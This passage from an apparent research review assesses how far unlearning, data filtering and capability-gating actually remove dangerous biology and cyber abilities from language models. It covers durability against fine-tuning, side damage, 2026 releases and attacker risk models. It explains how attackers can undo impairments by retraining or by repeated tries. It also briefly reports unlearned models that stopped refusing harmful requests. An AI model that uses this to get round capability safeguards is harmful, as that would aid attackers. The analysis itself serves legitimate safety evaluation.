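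For an open-weight model, a smaller impairment that survives fine-tuning is usually more useful than a larger one that doesn't. Suppose model A's impairment drops from 90% to 10% after fine-tuning on ten examples, while model B's stays at 40% through 50,000. Anyone who can run a short fine-tuning job gets a more capable assistant from A. A is the more limited model only for people who use it as downloaded, and they are probably the less dangerous group.

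If A's impairment withstands clever prompting, A is the better choice for a hosted model that users can't fine-tune.

In Sondej and Yang's tests, whatever unlearning achieved within the 0.1% limit on side damage survived retraining. If this holds more widely, a developer could achieve that lasting loss first and then add a deeper loss that retraining could reverse, without putting the lasting part at risk. The deeper loss would also reduce the model's general ability somewhat. That might be worthwhile for a hosted model, but with open weights it would mostly harm honest users, since an attacker could undo the deeper loss.

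Impairment that survives retraining can still be too small to matter. After retraining, the model treated with RMU, CIR and MCU was still 44% impaired in cybersecurity, so an attacker would have a model that keeps 56% of the original's above-chance score.

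## Whether the damage stays in the dangerous domain

If the lasting impairment is too small, a developer could apply stronger unlearning, but that usually damages other abilities, because dangerous and legitimate work draw on many of the same facts and methods. An intervention is selective if it lowers performance much more in the dangerous domain than elsewhere. The more selective it is, the more a developer can impair the dangerous domain before the model is no longer worth using. Each further step probably harms honest users more, because the first steps can damage specialist knowledge that few of them need, while later steps have to damage knowledge that many of them use.

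### Reading a trade-off curve

A trade-off curve plots impairment in the dangerous domain against losses in other domains, with one point for each setting of a method or each stage of a training run. Where the curve flattens, each further bit of impairment brings larger losses elsewhere. The more selective of two methods achieves more impairment for the same losses elsewhere. Comparing a single point from each method can mislead, because one developer may have applied its method more strongly.

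The result also depends on which losses count. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while a strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They plotted how badly each model predicted biology text against how badly it predicted other text. The strict filter gave the better trade-off when the other text was about culture, geography and history, but the weak filter did better when it was about medicine, chemistry and the environment.

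Li and colleagues found the same dependence when they tested Zephyr-7B. The table shows the impairment from RMU and three earlier methods, corrected for guessing. One of the earlier methods, SSD, weakens the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

| Method | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Virology (MMLU) | All MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 11% | 55% | 40% |
| SSD | 35% | 53% | 53% |
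| SCRUB | 51% | 44% | 21% |
| RMU | 84% | 97% | 3% |

RMU impaired ordinary virology even more than hazardous biology, although it is by far the most selective method when judged only by the MMLU average. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also found a clear trade-off on WMDP, and warns that low WMDP accuracy does not by itself show selective forgetting.

### RMU's losses on neighbouring subjects

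Li and colleagues reported scores for four MMLU subjects close to the ones they had unlearned. These are the percentages before and after RMU:

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

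Two of the models fell to about chance in virology, and all three lost between 40% and 64% of their above-chance score in computer security. Scores in college biology fell much less. The changes in college computer science could be noise, since that test has only 100 questions.

The MMLU average shows little of this damage because virology makes up only 166 of about 14,000 questions. Losing nearly all of its virology knowledge lowered Zephyr's average by only about 0.3 points.

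Part of the damage may come from the retain set, which was Wikipedia text and contained few examples of the harmless virology RMU should protect. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on general biology and computing but did not use them, because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set. Training on similar text could restore what the model was supposed to forget. They published the unused texts, hoping later methods could use them.

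They did not try to unlearn chemistry, although WMDP tests it, because they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities. They made this judgement in advance and reported no experiment that measured the harm.

For a more detailed picture, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and ranked Wikipedia articles by how close they were to each topic. For influenza B, the closest articles cover other influenza viruses, those around rank 50 to 100 cover viruses such as rhinovirus, and those beyond rank 500 are unrelated. A language model then wrote over 350,000 questions from the articles. The damage at distance x is:

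ripple effect at x = average over topics at distance x of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

All eight methods tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did the most damage near the target. Gradient difference and TAR also did heavy damage on distant topics. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly as topics got farther from the target. Methods that caused more forgetting near the target also tended to do more damage far away. The patterns for RMU and ELM were nearly the same on other models, so how far the damage spreads seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

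Rinberg and colleagues also found that unlearning lowered scores on the WMDP questions much more than on Wikipedia questions about closely related topics. They suspect that the methods suppress particular phrasings instead of whole concepts. If so, unlearning can be too narrow near the target and too broad further away. But C was the correct option in 44% of their Wikipedia questions, so an unlearned model that always chose C would score 44% on them, which could explain part of the gap.

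### The argument that the two can't be separated

Some critics argue that better methods won't confine the damage to the dangerous domain, because the dangerous ability and the useful one are often the same. A programmer who writes secure code has to understand how attackers break insecure code. The chemistry behind new medicines also applies to poisons.

Facts depend on each other too, and harmless facts can imply a dangerous one, as in Shumailov and colleagues' tiger example. Removing the harmless facts would hurt people who need them for other purposes, and weakening the model's reasoning would hurt everyone. The remaining option is to teach the model not to combine those particular facts. Critics expect this training to damage the model or be easy to undo, because neural networks tend to learn simple rules and such an exception isn't simple.

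The argument is too strong if taken literally. RMU impaired Zephyr by 84% in hazardous biology but by 11% in college biology. When Li and colleagues used RMU to unlearn physics, mathematics scores changed little. A model can therefore keep most of its score in a broad field while losing most of it in a specialist part of that field, but scores in hazardous and introductory virology fell together.

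RMU is also an easy test of separability, because it mostly suppresses knowledge. The model may still hold the facts that virology shares with general biology and use them to answer a college biology question, but fail when the text looks like virology. Data filtering is a better test of whether the knowledge itself can be separated. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, dropping only the biology articles made the model worse than an unfiltered model at predicting text on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

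They removed all of biology, though. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a much narrower part of it and saw little loss of general ability. Even so, Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier from that work catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The rest are harmless, and the model would lose them too.

Their own method, Selective Gradient Masking, isolates biology knowledge during training. In each layer, it reserves 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons and one of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words. Text labelled as biology can change only these reserved parts, which the developer sets to zero after training. The resulting model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model, but it predicted medicine, chemistry and environment text better than the strictly filtered one. The method slowed training on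 general knowledge by about 5%. The model had only 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful WMDP test, but the result suggests that some of the damage from filtering is avoidable.

The critics' argument is strongest for skills. The ability to exploit software probably comes partly from general training in programming, and none of these experiments tested whether a model that had lost this ability could still write good code. MMLU's computer science questions are multiple choice, so they don't measure how well a model writes code.

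### Different abilities for different users

If dangerous and useful knowledge overlap inside the model, a developer can still give users different levels of access. Providers can already do this by running several models or filters. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) does it within one set of weights.

They replace each weight matrix W in the model's MLPs with a sum of ordered components:

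W ≈ b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ

Each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. The setting r determines how many components the model uses. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, has 84 of these settings, each with ten possible values. A single round of extra training teaches the model to work with some of them lowered. A search then looks for a few settings that, when lowered, reduce performance in a dangerous subject while affecting other subjects as little as possible. The provider assigns a combination of values to each account and applies it whenever that account sends a prompt. Anyone with the weights could raise the settings again, so the method suits only hosted models.

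Vanagas and colleagues chose the settings using half of the test questions and measured their effect on the other half. The table shows the percentage points lost on the other half, with gains as negative numbers. The neighbouring subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science, and the distant subjects are philosophy, US history, international law and macroeconomics.

| Restriction | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity | Neighbouring subjects | Distant subjects |
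|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The effects are small. The biology restriction removed about 9% of the model's above-chance score in biology and slightly more in chemistry. The cybersecurity restriction lowered scores in both other subjects but not in cybersecurity. The figures for neighbouring subjects are based on about 170 questions, so a loss of 1.7 points means about three more wrong answers.

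The biology restriction had looked much better on the questions used to search for settings, where it lowered the biology score by 7.5 points and seemed to raise the score in neighbouring subjects by 2.9. Researchers who report results on the same questions they used to choose settings are therefore likely to overstate selectivity.

#### Why cybersecurity seemed harder to suppress

To find out why the cybersecurity restriction failed, Vanagas and colleagues tested 756 changes to the model, each turning down a single setting, and measured how much each change reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong ones. Among the 586 changes that kept the model reasonably fluent, the 90th-percentile effect on cybersecurity was only 36% as large as the average for biology and chemistry.

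However, the full model answered only 43.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, compared with 67.6% in biology and 53.4% in chemistry, and a restriction can only spoil answers that were right to begin with. Vanagas and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 87 questions per subject that the full model had answered correctly, matched by how large the right answer's lead was relative to other questions in the same subject. The difference between cybersecurity and biology was no longer detectable. Chemistry was still easier to suppress, and strong changes spoiled about 10 percentage points more answers there than in cybersecurity.

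Lower starting accuracy can therefore explain the gap with biology but not the gap with chemistry. With only 87 questions per subject, a modest difference from biology could still exist. The study also found no sign that cybersecurity was more closely tied to the MMLU subjects than biology and chemistry were, though none of the MMLU subjects required writing code.

#### Harmless restrictions that do damage together

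Restrictions that seem harmless when tested separately can do serious damage together. Suppose a model scores the right answer 10 points above the next best one, and each of two restrictions reduces that lead by 6. Under either restriction alone, the lead is 4 and the model still answers correctly. Under both, the right answer falls 2 points behind and the model answers wrongly. If every question were like this, neither restriction alone would lower accuracy, but the two together would lower it to zero.

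In SmolLM2, another small model that Vanagas and colleagues tested, none of the three restrictions alone changed the score on distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but together they lowered it by 17.1 points. The effect was milder in Qwen. It answered 92 questions on neighbouring subjects correctly under the biology restriction alone and under the chemistry restriction alone, and got three of them wrong when both applied at once.

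Early unlearning steps may reduce the margin by which a model favors many right answers without changing any of them, and a later step of the same size may then make many of them wrong. A developer who unlearns several subjects should therefore test the final model as well as each step. The same effect could also make ordinary unlearning do more damage outside the dangerous domain as it gets deeper.

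### Incoherent text and weaker refusals

Multiple-choice scores can also miss damage to a model's writing. Li and colleagues tested conversation with MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10. RMU lowered Zephyr's score only from 7.33 to 7.10, but LLMU lowered it to 1.00. SCRUB's effect on virology scores looked moderate in the first table, but it lowered the MT-Bench score to 1.43 and left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

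*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* ended a run when the model's loss on retained text rose above 3, because at that level the output became nonsense or repeated one word dozens of times.

Unlearning can also change how a model responds to ordinary safety questions. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used NPO to make a Qwen model unlearn refusals rather than dangerous knowledge. When a user asked whether to step in front of a truck, the original model firmly said no, but the altered one replied with a few lines of code.

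Removing knowledge can also weaken refusals. One of the six Llama versions stopped refusing harmful requests. But *SoSBench* (2025) found that RMU versions of Zephyr and Mixtral gave fewer answers that broke safety policies when asked about hazardous science. This doesn't prove that the models still refused, because gibberish wouldn't break a policy either.

### Costs to defenders and medical researchers

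People whose legitimate work is closest to the dangerous topics lose the most. Security staff would get a model that has lost around half of its above-chance score on basic computer security questions. Medical researchers would lose help with viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Viral vectors are the subject of 228 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that viral vectors are valuable for gene therapy, but included them because they thought wide public access to this knowledge would do little good and could do harm.

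WMDP also tests some knowledge that mainly helps defenders. *Token Buncher* (2025) considers a significant part of the benchmark benign and cites a question about screening DNA orders, which companies do to catch dangerous requests. In cybersecurity, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* found that the harmless questions tended to be more basic and central, so losing that knowledge could affect many ordinary users.

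Shilov and colleagues' method produces a fuller and a more restricted version of a model in one training run, which would make it easier to give approved users of a hosted model the fuller one. The developer can keep the reserved biology parameters for medical researchers and delete them for everyone else. Vanagas and colleagues' dials could do the same for individual accounts. But users with different restrictions can share answers, so the provider also has to consider what they could achieve together.

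### Whether partial impairment is a choice

In these studies, researchers mostly stopped at partial impairment because going further would have done too much damage to the model's other abilities. Li and colleagues left chemistry knowledge intact for this reason, and Sondej and Yang stopped CIR once loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. Vanagas and colleagues allowed perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, to rise by at most 10%, and no cybersecurity restriction met that limit. These groups decided how much damage they would accept and settled for the impairment they could achieve within that limit, rather than choosing a level of impairment that would be enough to stop an attacker.

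Even if a method affected only the dangerous knowledge, developers would still have some reasons to impair a capability partially. For example, they may only want to avoid adding to what attackers already have, or they may want the model to mislead novices with plausible errors. But they would need to protect legitimate work only for the few people who use the dangerous knowledge itself, and a hosted service could give those people separate access. For most developers, partial impairment is therefore a compromise, and a more selective method would be a reason to impair the capability further.

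## Released models with reduced cyber ability

Developers tried to limit cyber ability in three commercial models released in 2026. Anthropic experimented with reducing it while training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, and chose not to deliberately train Claude Opus 5, released in July, on cybersecurity tasks. Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from two phases of training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October. None of the three has been shown to use unlearning in the strict sense, which means removing something a trained model has already learned.

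Opus 4.7's scores alone are not enough to determine how much effect Anthropic's efforts to reduce its cyber ability had. Measuring that would require comparing it with a second version of the same model, trained without those efforts.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could abuse, and an exploit is the code or input that abuses it. Many flaws only make a program crash. A full exploit usually makes the program run instructions the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution), and modern software has several defences against this. A model can therefore be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them.

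In OSS-Fuzz, one of the tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model had to find and exploit flaws in about 830 targets from 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws were. It earned 0.2 for a crash that showed a memory error and up to 1.0 for taking control of what the program did next. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the targets, and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates as stronger in cybersecurity, did so on 80%. But Opus 5 earned full marks on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

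Those counts are small. If the two models were equally good at writing exploits, 17 successes would still split this unevenly about one time in twenty. Other tests make the difference clearer, and also show how far Opus 5 had moved beyond its predecessor, Opus 4.8:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
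| Firefox, attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the Firefox test, each model made 250 attempts to turn crashes found by an earlier model into working exploits. Among attempts that made at least partial progress, Opus 5 completed the exploit 60% of the time and Mythos 5 98% of the time. Anthropic interprets the models' similar rates of partial progress as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. But the test supplies the crashes, so partial progress measures an early stage of exploitation. The evidence about finding vulnerabilities comes mainly from OSS-Fuzz.

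"Reduced" is an odd description of Opus 5, which produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2 for Opus 4.8. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvement. Leaving cybersecurity tasks out of training is a much milder step than filtering the training data, because the model can still learn about security from ordinary text and code.

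### Attacks that need no new exploit

Anthropic also gave early versions of Opus 5 to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had the models attack simulated networks, which requires completing a long series of linked steps.

Opus 5's weakness in writing exploits was barely noticeable in simulated attacks. It took over one simulated company network from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a similar network with basic security measures, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On a simulated industrial control system, it completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but did not finish. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, poorly secured networks once they had access.

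The result is probably due to weaknesses built into the networks that are common in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker who can log in with a reused password doesn't need a new exploit. The two company networks also had no defenders who responded to the attack, so the tests provide little evidence about attacks on well-guarded targets.

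Moonshot's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, is a clearer example. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes tests by government agencies in which K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most cyber-capable models in the comparison averaged 20. Yet K3 completed a simulated network attack, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its overall estimate of K3's cyber capability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

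### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the training that turns a model into a capable assistant. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement partly to some security material in the general data for mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training. The other source was security tasks in the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

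Moonshot took out both for the open-weight release and kept the general programming tasks. It then ran an internal test of exploit development, based on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's results for four models:

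| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another Chinese developer | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks, but cut its successes by only about a tenth. The drop in successes is more useful for judging risk, because an attacker benefits from the tasks the model solves.

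There is also some doubt about whether the removal had any effect. The four scores match 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks solved out of 21, though a test with a multiple of 21 tasks, or many more tasks, could produce the same rounded figures. If the test has 21 tasks, the whole reduction is two tasks, and two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large in the same direction by chance about a quarter of the time. Moonshot could settle this by publishing the number of tasks and repeating the test.

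K3.1 Pro's lead over K3 is much too large to be chance, even with only 21 tasks. If we take the scores at face value, post-training with the security data added 57 points to K3's score, and post-training without it added almost 48, so most of the gain didn't depend on the data that Moonshot removed. Either the filter missed a lot of security material, or general programming practice teaches a model most of what it needs to write exploits. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 points to the second explanation, since Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on such tasks either.

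Moonshot's approach also differs from the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models were never trained on the filtered material. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so K3's security knowledge was presumably still present when the new training began.

### Whether the release met Moonshot's aim

Moonshot aimed only to avoid advancing the frontier of cyber capability, not to make a harmless model, so an 81% success rate does not conflict with its goal. Maier reports that the company considers K3.1 Pro weaker in this area than proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that cyber capability should spread gradually, and that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

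By Moonshot's own figures, the release probably met this goal. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which also has open weights, scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro, while the version with the security data would have beaten both. But if the test has 21 tasks, each of these models is only one task ahead of the next, too close to rank reliably. Outsiders also can't run the test used for the comparison with proprietary models.

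Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, about as capable in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in April. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Z.AI released the model's weights in August. If Lambert is right, the small reduction in K3.1 Pro's cyber ability did little to limit the capabilities attackers could download.

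Moonshot may also have had legal reasons. The Indian Express reported that, the week before the launch, China had proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. Moonshot may have expected the proposal, but it can't have removed the data in response to it, because training a model of this size takes much longer than a week. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. Withholding a model's weights gives more protection than partly reducing its cyber ability.

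### After the weights came out

Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they appeared on Hugging Face that day, under a licence that lets users modify and fine-tune the model. It sets commercial conditions for large companies, but someone who wanted to put the security training back would have little reason to obey the licence.

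When Moonshot announced the model, nobody outside the company had verified its cyber results. Outside testers can now run the released version, but they would also need the version trained with the security data to repeat the comparison.

Testing durability would involve training the released model on security tasks and measuring how much training it needs to get from 81.0% to 90.5%. OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released gpt-oss in 2025. Besides the biology training described earlier, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text. After this training, the model still did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3.

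Training K3.1 Pro further would be expensive because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active at a time. Few individuals could afford it, though a government or a well-funded criminal group probably could. The small size of the reduction matters more than its durability, because an attacker who already has a model that solves 81% of the tasks may not bother to train it to solve the rest.

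### What each comparison can show

Moonshot's comparison has the better design. Moonshot compared the released model with a version of the same model trained with the security data, so model size and earlier training can't explain the difference. However, according to Maier, the announcement gives no details of the training data or the computing power used. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Moonshot replaced the missing security tasks with other training tasks or trained the released version less.

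Anthropic compares different models, so its figures can't isolate the effect of leaving out cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 might write better exploits because of its size, its data or some other part of its training. But Anthropic finds Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and in AI research, where a general difference in ability should also have shown up. This gives some reason to suspect a cause specific to cybersecurity, though the evidence is indirect. Comparing Opus 5 with a version of it trained on cybersecurity tasks would be much more convincing.

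Anthropic's tests are stronger because they separate the stages of an attack, include hundreds of attempts, and come with results from a government institute. Moonshot reports one score for the finished exploit, so a model that couldn't find the flaw would get the same zero as one that found it but couldn't exploit it.

The two companies' scores also can't be compared with each other. Moonshot's test and ExploitBench both require working exploits against defended software, but Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks and achieved code execution on none of ExploitBench's. K3.1 Pro's 81% could therefore correspond to a much lower score on Anthropic's tests.

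### One missing stage or a small loss everywhere

Opus 5 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at one stage of an attack and nearly equal at another. A developer could instead make a model slightly worse at every stage. To compare the two approaches, suppose an attack has five stages and a model gets through each 90% of the time. One developer lowers the success rate at every stage by 9 percentage points, and another lowers it at a single stage by all 45 points.

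| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | No loss | 9 points off every stage | 45 points off one stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try at each stage | 59% | 35% | 30% |
| Up to three tries at each stage | over 99% | 97% | 83% |
| One try, with outside help that restores one weakened stage to 90% | 59% | 39% | 59% |

If an attacker gets only one try at each stage, it makes little difference whether the loss of ability is concentrated in one stage or spread across all of them. Repeated tries almost cancel a spread-out loss but have less effect on a concentrated one. Outside help is more effective against a concentrated loss, because help with the one weak stage removes the loss entirely. The figures assume that tries are independent and that a failed try doesn't alert the defender. These assumptions are reasonable for someone developing an exploit on their own computer, but not for someone already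 inside a company's network.

An attacker can easily repeat attempts when a computer can check whether an exploit works. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of its Firefox attempts, so if attempts were independent and equally difficult, three of them would produce at least one exploit about 89% of the time, close to Mythos 5's 88.4% with a single attempt. Similarly, K3.1 Pro would need only four or five attempts per task, instead of three, to match the version with the security data. Some flaws are harder to exploit than others, so extra attempts would help less in practice. Even so, a moderate loss of ability at the exploitation stage mostly means the attacker needs more computing time. A model that almost never succeeds, like Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench, hinders the attacker much more.

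An attacker could also use Opus 5 to find flaws and pass them to a human expert or a different model for help exploiting them. Lambert describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He notes that even a working exploit is only part of an attack, because a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

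Concentrating the loss of ability on exploitation also spares more defensive work. Someone who maintains a program needs to find its flaws to fix them, but often doesn't need a full exploit. Anthropic's access rules for Opus 5 already use this distinction. Anyone may use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but classifiers (separate models that screen conversations) block the same search in compiled programs, where it more often helps attackers. Vetted security professionals can apply to have some blocks removed.

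An open-weight developer can't enforce such rules, so it would have to build the distinction into the weights. A model that found flaws well but rarely exploited them would be a better fit for Moonshot's argument about checking old software than one that completes 81% of the exploits in its test. Moonshot could measure how close K3.1 Pro comes to that by scoring both versions on finding flaws as well as exploiting them.

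## How much impairment is enough

Kimi K3.1 Pro solves 81% of the exploits in Moonshot's test, but we can't infer from that score how many successful attacks its release will cause. The total harm also depends on how many people use the model for attacks, how often they succeed, and how much harm each success does. To judge whether an impairment is large enough, a developer has to estimate its effect on these quantities and then decide how much risk to accept.

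### From a capability to a risk

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate expected harm separately for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The harm that AI adds is the total harm with AI minus the total harm without it. Impairing a model can reduce only this added harm. In the invented example below, each successful attack costs its victims $1 million.

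| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected harm | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 2% | $20 million | |
| Intact model | 3,000 | 4% | $120 million | $100 million |
| Partly impaired model | 3,000 | 3% | $90 million | $70 million |
| Model that no longer raises the chance of success | 3,000 | 2% | $60 million | $40 million |

In the last row, attackers do no better per attempt than they did without AI, but the model still adds $40 million of harm because it lets them try three times as often.

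Impairment most directly lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. It may also reduce the number of attempts, if people give up on a model after repeated failures. But an impaired model can still do much of the work that makes attempts easy, such as writing thousands of convincing emails, because that work requires no dangerous knowledge. The harm from each successful attack falls only if the model has lost the abilities that would have made the attack bigger. For example, it might still help someone break into one computer but not spread through a whole network.

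Real estimates also suggest that lowering the chance of success isn't enough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine attack scenarios, treating the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes. It estimates that the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven scenarios. The number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage per attack all contributed, and none dominated. The paper calls these results tentative, and AI systems have improved a lot since.

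How much impairment is enough also depends on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm that AI adds by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a hosted model that anyone can use, lower for one with restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. If open weights had a factor of 2, a developer would have to halve the added harm to make an open release as safe as hosting the intact model. Nobody has measured this factor, and Anterola and colleagues describe all their values as illustrative.

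### Twenty steps in a row

The chance of completing an attack is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps worked. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, failing any of them ends it, and a user with the model's help completes each step 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the user completes the attack with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If impairment lowers the success rate per step to 85%, the overall chance falls to 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. With a chance level of zero, the impairment formula gives a loss of only 11%, but about nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded now fail.

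Now suppose the user gets up to three tries at each step and can see right away when one has failed. The chance of getting through a step rises to 1 − 0.05³ with the intact model and 1 − 0.15³ with the impaired one. The chance of completing all 20 steps is then about 99.8% and 93%, respectively, so the same impairment prevents only about one success in 16.

If the user finds out only at the end that something went wrong, the result lies in between. A user who tries the whole attack three times succeeds at least once 74% of the time with the intact model and 11% of the time with the impaired one.

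How much impairment is enough depends heavily on how many times the attacker can try. The table shows how low the success rate per try must be to cut the attacker's overall chance of success to a tenth of what it was with the intact model.

| Tries at each step, with failures visible | Overall chance with the intact model | Success rate per try needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 85% |
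| 3 | 99.8% | 52% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 20% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 2% |

If an attacker can check a hundred versions of an exploit in a day, impairing the model would hold them back only if it almost always failed. Few attackers could repeat a laboratory experiment that often. A moderate impairment may therefore prevent much more harm in biology than in software, at least at steps where success depends on the model's advice rather than on manual skill.

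In software, impairment often just raises the attacker's costs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If an impairment halved the model's success rate and the attacker ran twice as many tries, each exploit would cost about $2,000, which would deter very few of the people willing to pay $1,000.

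### What independence leaves out

These calculations assume that each try is independent. But a model that lacks a fact will probably give the same bad advice every time. Suppose the impaired model fails 15 times in 100, and 10 of those failures happen because it lacks something the step requires, so trying again doesn't help. With three tries at each step, the chance of completing all 20 steps is 12%, compared with 93% if every failure were random. Missing knowledge therefore protects much better than random error, until the attacker looks up the missing fact or asks another model.

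Attackers also differ in skill. An average success rate of 85% per step could mean that half of the attackers succeed 95% of the time and the other half 75%. With one try at each step, about 18% of attackers would then complete the attack, rather than 4%, and nearly all of them would come from the more skilled half. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model uses the same probabilities for every kind of attacker and omits correlations between stages.

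Some steps can also succeed in more than one way. An attacker might get into a network by tricking an employee (phishing) or by exploiting a flaw in its software:

chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by exploit)

Suppose an attacker can break into a system either with an exploit or by a second, independent route. If each works half the time, the attacker gets in 75% of the time. Halving the chance of a working exploit lowers this only to 62.5%, a reduction of one sixth. Measuring the impairment on exploits alone would show a reduction of one half, which makes it look three times as effective as it is.

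### An absolute danger threshold

One possible standard is a fixed level of danger that a model must stay below, whatever else is available. Anthropic uses two such levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do even more damage.

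CB-1 and CB-2 probably call for different kinds of impairment. Plausible errors that a novice can't detect might be enough to keep a model below CB-1. Anyone able to attempt a novel weapon would presumably have more expertise and notice many of those errors, so keeping a model below CB-2 would require a real loss of its ability to reason about the subject.

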